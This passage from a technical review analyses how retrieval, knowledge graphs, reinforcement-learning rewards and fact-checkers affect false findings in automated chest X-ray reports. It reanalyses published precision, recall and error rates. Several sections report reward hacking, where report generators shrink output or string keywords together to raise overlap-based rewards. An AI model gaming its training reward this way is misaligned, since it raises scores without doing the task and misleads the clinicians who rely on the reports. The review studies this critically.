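The prompt module uses the combined information to predict the status of each disease. It scores whether the report should mention a disease separately from what the report should say about it. A score *z* measures the evidence for a mention. The module adds *z* to the individual scores for "positive", "negative" and "uncertain", and gives "not mentioned" a score of −*z*. For example, if *z* is 0.5 and the three individual scores are 0.2, 1.0 and −1.0, the totals are 0.7 for positive, 1.5 for negative, −0.5 for uncertain and −0.5 for not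 mentioned. Negative has the highest total, so the generator receives a token that marks the disease as negative.

For each version, Fan and colleagues report a false-positive rate and a hallucination rate, which is the share of asserted findings that are not in the reference. The row with fixed loss weights comes from a separate experiment.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | Hallucination rate | False-positive rate |
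|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base version | 0.487 | 0.490 | 0.460 | 41.5% | 8.6% |
| Retrieval module only | 0.473 | 0.547 | 0.477 | 46.0% | 10.8% |
| Fusion module only | 0.480 | 0.550 | 0.482 | 44.7% | 10.5% |
| Prompt module only | 0.469 | 0.532 | 0.467 | 43.9% | 10.3% |
| All three, fixed loss weights | 0.469 | 0.527 | 0.467 | 48.1% | 10.7% |
| All three, learned loss weights | 0.508 | 0.518 | 0.483 | 39.1% | 8.1% |

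(The hallucination rate isn't exactly one minus the precision, probably because the two use different averages.)

The retrieval module raised F1 but also produced more false findings. The false-positive rate rose from 8.6% to 10.8%, which means about 26% more false findings, since all versions were tested on the same reports. If both error rates are calculated from counts pooled over all the reports, true findings rose by only about 5%, which would mean roughly four extra false findings for each extra true one.

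The full system has the lowest error rates, and its false-positive rate implies about 6% fewer false findings than the base version. Fan and colleagues conclude that the modules work better together than alone. But with fixed loss weights, the same three modules had a hallucination rate of 48.1%, higher than the base version and higher than any single module. The improvement to 39.1% came from changing how training weights its two losses:

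loss = e⁻ᵃ × text loss + e⁻ᵇ × label loss

The system learns *a* and *b* along with its other parameters. Such schemes normally include a term that stops the weights from shrinking, but Fan and colleagues left it out. Without that term, a larger *a* or *b* always lowers the total loss, so training keeps reducing both weights. They report that training was stable, but it isn't obvious why this should make false findings rarer. Learning only one of the two weights left the hallucination rate at about 47%.

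They don't say how they weighted the losses in the base and single-module versions, so the ablation can't separate the benefit of combining the modules from that of the weighting. It also doesn't test the full system without its retrieval module on MIMIC-CXR. The MIMIC-CXR results therefore show that a system with retrieval can produce fewer false findings, but not that retrieval caused the reduction.

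The gain over earlier work is also modest. RG-MVR's F1 was 0.483. PromptMRG's published F1 was 0.476, but it scored 0.455 when Fan and colleagues evaluated both systems in the same way. On IU X-ray, without further training, RG-MVR had the highest BLEU-4 in the comparison, at 0.110, but its F1 of 0.202 was below PromptMRG's 0.211.

### Twenty-two examinations from another hospital

Fan and colleagues tested RG-MVR with and without retrieval on the 22 examinations from a Chinese hospital. Label F1 was 0.099 for the base system, 0.071 for RG-MVR and 0.049 for RG-MVR without retrieval. All three scores are very low, and the 95% confidence interval for RG-MVR runs from 0 to 0.155, so the ranking is weak evidence that any of them is better.

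The individual counts are more informative. The published error rates imply the counts in this table and a total of 23 positive findings in the radiologists' reports.

| Version | Findings asserted | Correct | False | Reports with a false finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base system | 53 | 4 | 49 | 20 |
| RG-MVR | 24 | 3 | 21 | 9 |
| RG-MVR without retrieval | 23 | 2 | 21 | 15 |
| RG-MVR given the correct disease labels | 19 | 14 | 5 | 5 |

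RG-MVR made less than half as many false claims as the base system, mainly because it made fewer claims. It found only three of the 23 true findings. It made 21 false findings with or without retrieval, but they appeared in nine reports with retrieval and 15 without it. Retrieval therefore looks helpful only when counting reports with a false finding rather than the false findings themselves.

For the last version, Fan and colleagues gave the generator the disease labels from the radiologist's report in place of its own predictions. False findings fell from 21 to five, and correct ones rose from three to 14. No real system has this information, but the test suggests that the main problem was recognising disease in unfamiliar images, which past reports from Boston did little to solve.

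Two physicians also reviewed the drafts from the base system and RG-MVR:

| Drafts containing | Base system | RG-MVR | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any incorrect or unsupported statement | 22 | 20 | 0.500 |
| An unsupported comparison | 20 | 9 | 0.001 |
| An unsupported device or procedure statement | 15 | 7 | 0.021 |

The reduction in unsupported comparisons is large and consistent. Judging by the P value, 11 drafts lost theirs and none gained one. For devices and procedures, nine drafts improved and one got worse. The P values aren't corrected for the three tests. Multiplying each by three, a simple correction, leaves the result for comparisons clearly significant but raises the P value for devices and procedures to about 0.06.

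Twenty of the 22 drafts from RG-MVR still contained at least one error. The physicians also noted missing content in every draft from both systems.

Fan and colleagues matched the text afterwards to work out which system had written each report, and couldn't confirm exactly which files the physicians had seen. The two physicians also may not have worked independently. Apart from formatting, their notes on missed content were identical for 21 of the 22 examinations with each system. Two people describing the same omissions would normally choose different words, so the review may amount to a single opinion.

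It is also unclear why RG-MVR made fewer comparisons. Its stored reports come from MIMIC-CXR, where comparisons are common, and Fan and colleagues don't mention removing them. In one of their MIMIC-CXR examples, RG-MVR's report includes "hilar contours are stable" (the hila are where the large vessels and airways enter the lungs), which they highlight as a match with the radiologist's report. The physicians didn't review RG-MVR without retrieval, so the prompts, the training weights or the retrieved reports could explain the drop from 20 drafts to nine.

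## Graphs used as training rewards and as checks on finished reports

The systems described so far give the generator knowledge before it writes, and most never check the finished report. Graphs can also be useful after a report is generated. During training, a program can extract a graph from the generated report, compare it with the graph of the radiologist's report and use the overlap as a reward. In clinical use, there is no radiologist's report yet, so a checker can instead compare the generated statements with the image or the patient's record.

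### How a score becomes a reward

Training with rewards, as in KERM, is a form of reinforcement learning. For an earlier system, Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, used the loss

loss = −(*r*(sampled) − *r*(greedy)) × log P(sampled)

*r* is the reward. The generator writes the sampled report by drawing each word at random from its predicted probabilities, and the greedy report by always taking the most probable next word. If the sampled report scores 0.5 and the greedy one 0.4, training raises the probability of every word in the sampled report, including those in any false statements.

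Many newer systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several reports for the same image and compares each with the group:

advantageᵢ = (*rᵢ* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes reports with a positive advantage more likely. If all the reports in a group contain the same invented finding, their rewards fall by a similar amount. This penalty largely cancels out when the advantages are calculated, so training does little to discourage the finding.

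### Matching entities and catching contradictions

Miura and colleagues' simpler reward is the F1 score between the disease and anatomy terms in the generated report and those in the radiologist's report. In their example, the reports share only "pleural" and "effusion", which gives a reward of 0.33 even though the radiologist had ruled out a left pleural effusion and the generated report describes one that has grown.

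The second reward adds an entailment model, a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each term, the system takes the sentence that contains it and finds the most similar sentence in the other report. If the model labels the two as contradictory, the term gets no credit, so the invented effusion above would get none. The model was right on 77.8% of test pairs from radiology reports, so some of these labels will be wrong.

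The table gives results on MIMIC-CXR for five common findings. The last column uses the same formula as before, which should be nearly exact here because the scores come from pooled counts.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | False findings per 100 reference findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.489 | 0.411 | 0.447 | 43 |
| CIDEr reward | 0.500 | 0.513 | 0.506 | 51 |
| BERTScore reward | 0.463 | 0.675 | 0.549 | 78 |
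| BERTScore and entity rewards | 0.463 | 0.732 | 0.567 | 85 |
| BERTScore and entailment rewards | 0.503 | 0.651 | 0.567 | 64 |

All the rewards raised F1 but also increased the number of false findings. The number roughly doubled with the entity reward, although BERTScore alone produced most of that increase. Adding the entailment reward to BERTScore cut false findings by about 18% and lowered recall only slightly. This is fairly good evidence that penalising contradictions helps, but on IU X-ray the same change reduced false findings only from about 51 to 49.

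Miura and colleagues also reimplemented an older system for comparison, with a reward based on disease labels. It had a precision of 0.664 and a recall of 0.187, or about nine false findings per 100 reference findings. That was far fewer false findings than any other system in the comparison, but it missed more than four fifths of the true findings.

### RadGraph overlap as a reward

With RadGraph's labels, a contradiction shows up as a mismatch and needs no separate entailment model. Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, therefore used RadGraph overlap as a reward. The formula is the one FactMM-RAG uses to compare reports, here with only the labelled entities of the generated report (*G*) and the reference (*R*):

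reward = 2|*G* ∩ *R*| / (|*G*| + |*R*|)

One of their examples has seven entities. An "increased" "opacity" in the "right" "lower" "lobe" suggests "infection", and "pneumothorax" is absent. Some possible generated reports would score as follows:

| Generated report | Entities | Matches | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased right lower lobe opacity, no pneumothorax | 6 | 6 | 0.92 |
| Increased right lower lobe opacity | 5 | 5 | 0.83 |
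| Increased right lower lobe opacity and pneumothorax | 6 | 5 | 0.77 |
| Hazy right lower lobe opacity, no pneumothorax | 6 | 5 | 0.77 |
| No pneumothorax | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

In this example, inventing a collapsed lung lowers the reward by 0.06 compared with leaving it out. Writing "hazy" for "increased" lowers it by the same amount. The reward is therefore higher for the true report, but the penalty does not depend on how dangerous the error is.

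Delbrouck and colleagues also tried two versions that include relations. In the looser version, an entity matches if the two reports also agree on whether it has a relation to another entity. The strict version also requires the same type of relation and the same target. The looser version worked best. It raised label F1 for the five common findings from 0.448 to 0.622, while the strict version reached 0.514. They suggest that the strict version rewards partly correct statements too little, since only 20.4% of the relations its generator wrote were right.

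Precision and recall for each type of entity show what the looser reward changed. For every 100 words that describe a present observation in the radiologists' reports, the generator's matching words rose from about 16 to 30 and its unmatched words from about 43 to 59. Unmatched words for absent observations fell from about 114 to 48. The reports therefore became more accurate overall, but false statements that a finding is present probably became more common, while false or needless statements that a finding is absent probably became rarer. These are counts of words, so a correct synonym also counts as unmatched.

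The reward nearly eliminated expressions of doubt. Recall for uncertain observations fell from 3% to zero, and about 30% of the words that radiologists had marked as uncertain appeared in the generated reports as definitely present or absent. In a similar example from Miura and colleagues, the radiologist writes that mild oedema "cannot be excluded" and the generator states that it is present. Reporting a possible disease as definite is an unsupported statement, even if the radiologist mentioned the same disease.

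In one of Delbrouck and colleagues' examples, the generated report describes a small right pleural effusion and then states that there is no pleural effusion. The reward formula can encourage such contradictions. If the reference mentions an effusion at all, one of the two statements will match, and adding one matching and one non-matching entity raises any score below 1. The reward does nothing to prevent these contradictions, though the example doesn't prove that it caused this one.

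Two radiologists compared the new system's reports with those from Miura and colleagues' entailment version on up to 100 examinations. Both preferred the new system on average. They judged correctness, completeness and consistency together, so their preference doesn't show whether the new system reported fewer false findings.

### Saying less, and stringing keywords together

Delbrouck and colleagues warn that a generator trained on entity overlap alone may stop writing sentences and produce text such as "left lower right base uper opacities pleural cardiopulmonary cardiopulmonary atelectasis". They therefore gave BERTScore the same weight as the RadGraph reward and kept a little ordinary training. With this mixture, the median report length rose from 25% below the radiologists' to 7% below.

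Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, tested training without that protection. They trained RadVLM, a vision-language model for chest X-rays, with GRPO, using one reward at a time and sampling eight reports per image. GLEU is a word-overlap score related to BLEU, and RadGraph F1 is one component of RadCliQ.

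| Reward | Label F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490 | 0.190 | 0.291 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 0.570 | 0.258 | 0.327 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 0.565 | 0.239 | 0.331 | 206 |
| GLEU | 0.560 | 0.253 | 0.337 | 209 |
| RadGraph F1, strict version | 0.341 | 0.201 | 0.235 | 93 |

Training on strict RadGraph F1 cut the reports to less than half their length and made them worse on most other measures. Gundersen and colleagues call this a strong sign of reward hacking, meaning that the generator raises its score without doing the task better. Training on the other rewards even led to larger gains in the looser version of RadGraph F1 used for testing. The reports probably shrank because extra detail rarely matches the reference report in both its relation and its target, so a few safe phrases score better than a full description.

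Training with RadCliQ as the reward also shortened the reports, by 17%, but label F1 rose, so the removed statements may have been mostly wrong. That would be a real reduction in unsupported statements. But Gundersen and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately, so the rise in F1 could also reflect better recall.

*REVA-PO* (2026) calls the keyword problem "reward inversion", because an incoherent list of common medical terms can score higher than a more useful report. To avoid this, it uses BLEU-4 as the reward, which gave better results on the other measures than RadGraph F1 did. BLEU-4 favours complete sentences, but its score barely changes when a report omits a "no", so it is an odd choice for preventing false findings.

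Most of the training reward in *DobicVLM* (2026) does not depend on whether a report's findings are true. Out of a maximum of 1, a report earns 0.30 for having the right section headings, up to 0.30 for naming the body parts on a list, up to 0.05 for an acceptable length and up to 0.35 for word overlap with the radiologist's impression. A report can therefore earn 0.65 even if every finding in it is false.

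### Rewards for individual findings

Rewards based on a list of findings avoid the keyword problem. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) divides the number of correct abnormalities by the number that appear in either the prediction or the reference:

reward = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

It also penalises very short answers, because its designers found that discouraging them helped.

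This reward still encourages guessing, as the label F1 in KERM's reward does. A report that names two of four true findings and nothing false has a reward of 0.5. Adding a correct third finding raises the reward to 0.75, and adding a false one lowers it to 0.4, so a guess raises the reward on average if its chance of being right is above about 29%. More than that share of MAIRA-1's test references included an enlarged heart, so a generator could gain by adding one to every such report, whatever the X-ray showed. It would gain more by recognising which hearts are enlarged, so the image still matters, but the reward favours adding a common finding when the image is hard to read.

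*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) counteracts this by giving rare findings and rarely described regions more weight. It combines these label rewards with the average of three RadGraph scores of different strictness. The extra weight increases the reward for learning rare diseases, but it doesn't necessarily discourage guessing. If the weights multiply each finding's contribution to both the numerator and denominator of F1, a finding needs the same probability of being correct as before to be worth reporting, and a correct guess about a rare disease brings a larger reward.

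Another approach scores each part of the chest separately. In *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the generator draws a box around each region and describes it before writing the report. One reward measures how well it placed the boxes, and another compares its findings with the correct ones for each region. An effusion reported on the wrong side should then earn no credit, whereas matching words across the whole report would give it some.

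*SDR* (2026) treats a report as an unordered set of findings and rewards the generator for bringing its set closer to the radiologist's. Ignoring order makes sense for chest reports, where it rarely matters. The reward discourages false findings better when its distance measure places "effusion" and "no effusion" far apart.

Rewards based on the radiologist's wording can also reinforce invented comparisons with earlier images. In one example that Delbrouck and colleagues selected, the generated report includes the radiologist's phrase "no relevant change" and receives twice the reward of the ordinary generator's report.

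### Checking phrases against the image

Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, trained a separate model to check a finished report without a reference report. A program first converts each sentence into standard labels, using a clinician-curated lexicon of 101,088 entries. For example, "pulmonary vasculature engorged" becomes "vascular congestion". Each label also records whether the finding is present or absent and where it is, so the model checks different wordings of the same statement in the same way.

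Mahmood and colleagues created training examples by altering findings from real reports in three ways. If a report correctly described oedema, the altered versions might deny the oedema, move it to another part of the image, or replace it with a lung cyst. They produced about 27 million false examples from 1.6 million real ones.

The checker turns the image and each label into vectors and learns to place the image closer to its real labels than to the altered ones. For an image with real labels *f* and altered labels *a*, this part of the loss is

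loss = −average over *f* of log[exp(*s*_f/τ) / Σₐ exp(*s*ₐ/τ)]

where *s* is the similarity between the image and a label, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. A small network then uses both vectors to predict whether the finding is real and to draw a box around it. For a new report, the system flags a finding if this network judges it false, or if the predicted box doesn't match the location in the report.

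On four datasets, the checker classified between 90% and 94% of findings correctly. An older checker from the same group, which judged whole sentences and gave no locations, scored 78% to 84%. The new checker's boxes overlapped the correct ones by 0.49 to 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for MAIRA-2.

These accuracies are less impressive than they look because most of the examples were false. In the MS-CXR dataset, about 92% were findings altered to make them false. If the test set has the same mix, a checker that called everything false would be about 92% accurate, and this one was 94% accurate. The result on VinDr-CXR is stronger because the checker reached 90% accuracy with only about 73% of the examples altered. Mahmood and colleagues don't report how often the checker rejected true findings, which a hospital would need to know before using it.

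They also used the checker to estimate how many errors seven report generators made. Their score combined the share of findings that the checker classified as real with the overlap in location. They then computed the same score using the correct annotations, and the two sets of scores had a concordance of 0.997, where 1 means perfect agreement. For MAIRA-2 on one dataset, the estimated error was 0.619 and the true value was 0.633.

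But that agreement is between averages over many images. A checker that missed one false finding and wrongly flagged one true finding could still get the average right. The result therefore supports using the checker to compare generators more than trusting each flag. Mahmood and colleagues did not correct the reports or measure whether errors decreased, and the checker does not detect omitted findings.

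### Image scores and checklists

A checker can also use one model for the image and another for the report. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, November 2026) describes RAD-LINTER, which uses an existing image classifier to score nine findings. A small language model then compares the scores with the report. It should flag findings reported as present despite a score below 0.2, and findings omitted or reported as absent or uncertain despite a score above 0.6.

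Cheng and colleagues designed the test so that a checker needs both the report and the score. For each finding, they took one report that asserts it, one that doesn't, and a high and a low score from other patients. Pairing each report with each score gives two consistent and two inconsistent pairs. A checker that ignored either the report or the score could get only half of the pairs right.

RAD-LINTER classified 98.5% of 524 pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a program that used keywords and negation rules, and 52.7% for RAD-LINTER's language model without special training. RAD-LINTER wrongly flagged 0.6% of the consistent pairs, while the rule-based program wrongly flagged 24.4%. On a separate test that also included reports with harder wording, RAD-LINTER's accuracy was 93.4% and the rule-based program's was 75.3%.

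So the language model is good at comparing a report with a list of scores, but this doesn't mean that it finds 98.5% of the errors in real reports, because the test treats the scores as correct. If the classifier misses an effusion, RAD-LINTER should flag the true statement that the patient has one, and the test would count that as a success. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that radiologists next judge the flags on images paired with their own reports. The test also left out intermediate scores, where the classifier is least certain.

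In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design with labels from the patients' own reports. Their image model fills in a checklist of 12 findings without access to the sentence being checked. A second model, which has no access to the image, uses the checklist to decide whether the sentence is supported. Training rewards the image model when that decision agrees with the label.

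The test uses pairs of patients who differ in one labelled finding, so that a sentence is right for one and wrong for the other. On unseen patients, training improved the ability to tell the two cases apart by 12.6 percentage points with a rule-based checker and by 11.8 points with an independent medical language model, though both started near zero. The published figures imply that, after training, each checker rejected about 54% of the wrong sentences and 38% or 39% of the right ones. Despite the improvement, that is far too many false alarms for automatic correction.

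Vosoughi and colleagues also found that checkers disagree about how to treat findings that a checklist doesn't mention. One language model accepted correct denials of such findings, such as "no pleural effusion", only 1% of the time, while another accepted them 97% of the time. Marking every unmentioned finding as absent made most models accept nearly all correct denials, but also about 90% or more of the false ones. Graphs have the same problem, because a missing node can mean either that a finding is absent or that nobody recorded it.

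### A graph of one patient's record

A general medical graph can seldom be used to show that a plausible statement about one patient is false. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, May 2026) instead builds a separate graph for each patient. The graph links the diagnoses, medicines, test results, symptoms and procedures in that patient's hospital record through relations such as "prescribed" and "has diagnosis".

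One of the paper's examples changes "aspirin 81 mg" to "aspirin 325 mg". Both are real doses, so a general graph could contain both, and checking against it would not reveal the error. A graph that records this patient's prescription as 81 mg contradicts the changed sentence. A patient-specific graph would likewise contradict a reported history of diabetes if the patient's record rules it out.

CuraView checks discharge summaries, the documents that describe a hospital stay, one sentence at a time. For each sentence, it retrieves the 20 most relevant entities and their immediate neighbours, and a language model grades the evidence:

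| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E1 | The record explicitly supports the sentence |
| E2 | The record supports it indirectly |
| E3 | The record doesn't support it, but doesn't contradict it |
| E4 | The record contradicts it |

A statement that a patient has diabetes would get E2 if the record lists only long-term treatment with metformin. General medical knowledge is useful here because it links the drug to the disease. An invented appendectomy would get E3, since records don't usually list operations that never happened.

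Ye and colleagues tested CuraView by using a language model to insert errors into real summaries. On 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, the best version of CuraView found 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of its contradiction flags were right, for an F1 of 0.831. A method that retrieves ordinary text from the same records had an F1 of 0.639. From this comparison, they conclude that the graph greatly improves error detection.

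But most of that difference probably comes from training. The best version uses a language model fine-tuned on similar inserted errors, while the text-retrieval method uses Qwen3-Plus, a commercial model without that training. When CuraView also used Qwen3-Plus, its F1 for contradictions and unsupported sentences together was 0.658, only 0.019 higher than text retrieval. Having the patient's record therefore seems to matter much more than storing it as a graph. The scores might be lower on errors a generator makes naturally, since the fine-tuned model could have learned the style of the inserted ones.

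A patient's graph could catch some of the unsupported statements common in radiology reports, although Ye and colleagues did not test CuraView on such reports. It could contradict a report that describes an old pacemaker if the record documents that the patient never had one, and it could flag "unchanged" when the record lists no earlier X-ray. It would be less useful for a new effusion, because the X-ray may be the first evidence of it, and the record can then neither confirm nor refute it. A rule that removed every E3 statement would therefore delete some of the most important findings.

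### From a flag to a corrected report

None of these checking studies measured how many errors remained after a person or program acted on the flags. Even an accurate checker could make reports worse if a program deleted every flagged finding. Suppose the checker catches 90% of false findings and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If a generator produces 100 findings and 40 are false, deleting the flagged ones removes 36 false findings and six true ones, which may be acceptable. If only five are false, it removes four or five false findings and nine or ten true ones. With error rates like those of Vosoughi and colleagues' checklists, deletion would remove about 22 false and 23 true findings even when 40 of the 100 are false.

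In *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) used language models to look for errors in 1,000 real radiology reports, without the images. A single pass flagged 192 reports, but only 12 contained a real error. When a separate step re-examined each suspected error, the number of flagged reports fell to 88, of which 14 contained a real error. This more than halved the reviewers' work, but about five in six flags were still false alarms because real errors were rare. Flags on machine-written reports should be right more often, because false findings are much more common in them.

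Deleting a statement is also the wrong correction for many errors. If a report puts a catheter on the left when it is on the right, deletion removes the mistake but also the fact that the patient has a catheter. Mahmood and colleagues' predicted box could help a program correct the side in the report, but the box would sometimes be wrong, since its average overlap is about 0.5. If the checker wrongly rejects a correctly reported effusion, rewriting the sentence as "no pleural effusion" creates a false statement.

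## When medical knowledge removes a false finding and when it adds one

A graph, a learned memory or another patient's report can only change the base rate assumed for a finding, because none of them is evidence about the patient in the X-ray. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of the finding are the base-rate odds multiplied by the strength of the image evidence. A strength of 2 to 1 means that the appearance is twice as common in patients with the finding as in patients without it.

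### Atelectasis and a rib fracture

In a hypothetical example, one patient has an obvious pleural effusion and a faint shadow that might be atelectasis. Another has only a faint line on a rib that might be a fracture. A graph that links findures that occur together raises the prior probability of atelectasis in the first patient, because effusions often accompany it, and lowers that of the isolated fracture in the second.

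| Finding | Base rate | Image evidence | Probability after the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, without the graph | 10% | 2 to 1 | 18% |
| Atelectasis, with the graph | 40% | 2 to 1 | 57% |
| Rib fracture, without the graph | 2% | 20 to 1 | 29% |
| Rib fracture, with the graph | 0.5% | 20 to 1 | 9% |

For atelectasis, a base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The image doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or a probability of 18%. If the graph raises the base rate to 40%, the odds start at 2 to 3, and the image doubles them to 4 to 3, or 57%. The graph multiplies the odds by six and the image only by two, so the graph influences the result more than the X-ray does.

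Suppose the generator states any finding with a probability above 25%, the threshold that suits a system with an F1 of 0.5. With the graph, it reports the atelectasis and leaves out the fracture. Without the graph, it would do the opposite.

If the 40% is correct, 57 of every 100 patients like the first one have atelectasis. Without the graph, the generator misses all 57. With the graph, it reports atelectasis in all 100 patients and is wrong about 43 of them. The number of errors falls from 57 to 43, but the errors change from omissions to false findings.

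The graph has the opposite effect for the fracture. If the correct base rate is 0.5%, leaving the fracture out of the reports for 100 such patients avoids 91 false findings and misses nine real fractures. If the correct rate is 2%, it misses 29.

The graph can also pass on a mistake, because the 40% base rate for atelectasis applies only if the effusion is real. Suppose that 20% of all patients have an effusion, so that 2.5% of the rest have atelectasis, and that the system is right only half the time when it reports an effusion. The base rate should then be about 21% instead of 40%, and the probability of atelectasis after the image should be 35% instead of 57%.

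### Counting the same knowledge twice

The calculation assumes that the generator starts from the base rate of 10%, but a trained generator usually doesn't. It has learned from thousands of reports that effusions and atelectasis occur together, so it may already give atelectasis a probability of 57%. If the system then applies the graph's factor of six again, the odds rise from 4:3 to 8:1, or a probability of 89%, although only 57% of such patients have atelectasis. Double counting would also lower the probability of the fracture from 9% to about 2%.

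In general, with *w* as the weight the system gives to the graph,

final odds = generator's own odds × (graph's factor)ʷ

The correct *w* is 1 if the generator has learned nothing about the link and 0 if it has already learned the link fully. When the graph is part of the system during training, the training loss penalises overconfidence, so the system can learn a suitable weight. The loss does not correct the weight of text or graph facts added to a frozen generator.

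There is some evidence that generators learn such links from reports alone. *CWCD* (2026) describes a generator that attends less to the image and more to its own text as the report goes on. Its designers suspect that this teaches the generator false associations, such as oedema whenever the heart is enlarged. The links can also produce false reassurance. *RadJEPA* (2026) includes reports that rule out both effusion and pneumothorax although the patient has one of them, probably because radiologists often rule them out together.

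*RADAR* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid this duplication. It first writes a draft, and a separate classifier predicts findings from the image and the clinical context. RADAR keeps the draft's sentences about findings that the classifier also predicts. It then retrieves reports on similar patients, removes the sentences about those agreed findings, and gives the remaining sentences to the generator.

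This prevents the retrieved text from repeating what the generator already got right. But the remaining sentences describe findings that the draft and the classifier disagreed on or that neither reported. The system also removes all negative sentences, so each retrieved sentence reports a positive finding in another patient. The filter therefore selects text about the findings that the current image supports least.

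The ablation on MIMIC-CXR gives F1 both pooled, which counts every finding equally, and averaged equally over the 14 categories, which gives rare findings more weight.

| Version | Pooled F1 | Averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base generator | 0.565 | 0.402 |
| Trained to list the findings before the report | 0.624 | 0.442 |
| The same, with agreed sentences from the draft | 0.626 | 0.447 |
| Full RADAR, with retrieved sentences | 0.627 | 0.460 |

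Almost all of the gain in pooled F1 comes from training the generator to list its findings first. The retrieved sentences add 0.001 to the pooled score and 0.013 to the averaged one, so they may help a little with rare findings. Hou and colleagues don't report precision, so it is unclear whether the retrieved sentences also add false findings.

### GDMRG and findings that occur alone

GDMRG, a May 2026 system that builds a graph of co-occurring conditions into its classifier, is a good test of the fracture example. In one of the paper's cases, the version without the graph reports "multiple old healed rib fractures", and the full system leaves them out. Tang and colleagues call the fractures a hallucination, explaining that such isolated findings lack statistical and anatomical support in that patient's context.

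In another case, the version without the graph adds pulmonary oedema and the full system doesn't. However, the full system says that the support devices "remain in place", while the radiologist noted that a central line and a breathing tube had been removed. The graph has no information about which tubes a patient still has.

In the ablation, adding the graph to the otherwise complete system raised precision from 0.498 to 0.519 and recall from 0.605 to 0.610. These scores come from pooled counts, so they imply that false findings fell from 61 to 57 per 100 reference findings. Raising the classifier's threshold would have lowered recall, so the graph seems to do more than reduce the number of findings the classifier reports.

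The choice of threshold still affects the number of false findings far more than the graph does. GDMRG searches for the thresholds that work best. With standard thresholds, the full system has a precision of 0.618 and a recall of 0.471, or about 29 false findings per 100 reference findings. The search therefore improves recall but nearly doubles the number of false findings, whereas the graph removes four or five per 100 reference findings.

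A second experiment makes the graph's benefit look less secure. It compares a classifier for the 14 usual categories with one that also covers the aorta, the bones, the diaphragm and lung volume:

| Conditions | Links | Precision | Recall | False findings per 100 reference findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | None | 0.510 | 0.590 | 57 |
| 14 | Raw co-occurrence counts | 0.494 | 0.619 | 63 |
| 14 | GDMRG's method | 0.475 | 0.578 | 64 |
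| 18 | None | 0.494 | 0.614 | 63 |
| 18 | Raw co-occurrence counts | 0.497 | 0.600 | 61 |
| 18 | GDMRG's method | 0.519 | 0.610 | 57 |

GDMRG's graph lowered both precision and recall with 14 conditions. With 18, it improved precision and left recall almost unchanged. Tang and colleagues suggest that the four extra conditions act as hubs connecting the others. That is possible, but the 14-condition classifier without a graph has the same rate of false findings as the full system, and its recall is only 0.02 lower. The paper reports one value for each version, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

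The number of links matters too. GDMRG keeps the strongest 10%. Keeping 30% instead lowered precision to 0.449 and raised false findings to about 74 per 100 reference findings, with almost the same recall. The extra links join conditions that seldom occur together, so they raise base rates that should stay low.

The graph probably also removes some true isolated findings. Tang and colleagues found that, among patients with at least two abnormalities, F1 rose for most conditions but fell for fractures. Removing only false fractures would have raised F1, so the graph must have caused missed fractures, new false ones or both. They acknowledge a trade-off for localised injuries. Their test also leaves out patients whose only abnormality is a fracture, for whom the graph would lower the base rate most.

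### Right answers that retrieval turns wrong

A graph built into a classifier usually shifts probabilities by a moderate amount. Retrieved text can have a larger effect, because a language model can copy it. In *RULE*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by having LLaVA-Med-1.5 answer yes-or-no questions with and without reports from similar patients. GPT-4 wrote the questions, such as "Is there any pulmonary nodule?", from radiologists' reports.

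On MIMIC-CXR, retrieval lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 67.4%. Of the wrong answers with retrieval, 58.7% had been right without it. These figures imply that, out of every 100 answers, retrieval changed about 19 from right to wrong and about 11 from wrong to right. The 19 were a quarter of the answers the model had got right without retrieval. On IU X-ray, about 11 changed from right to wrong and about 13 from wrong to right, so accuracy rose slightly and most of the new errors were not visible in the average.

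RULE's remedy has two parts. The first chooses how many reports to retrieve. For each possible number, a statistical test on validation data checks whether the error rate stays below a chosen limit, and the system uses only numbers that pass. This guarantee on the error rate holds only if new patients resemble those in the validation data. The second part is direct preference optimisation, which Banerjee and colleagues used against invented comparisons. RULE's training pairs come from questions that the model answered correctly without the retrieved text but incorrectly with it, and the correct answer is the preferred one.

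With both parts, accuracy on MIMIC-CXR rose from 67.4% to 83.9%. But the base model reached 82.5% without retrieval when it always chose its most probable next word, so retrieval and training together may add little more than one percentage point on this collection. On IU X-ray the gain is much larger, from 76.9% to 87.8%. Some of the published scores must be wrong, because RULE's F1 on MIMIC-CXR is higher than both its precision and its recall.

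*MMed-RAG* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which describes the same group's next system, tested more directly whether the model uses the image. The researchers replaced eye images with noisy pictures from other patients, for which the correct answers were different, but kept the reports retrieved for the original images. In 55.1% of the cases where the model had answered wrongly from the noisy picture alone, with the reports it gave the answer for the original image, an answer that could only have come from the text.

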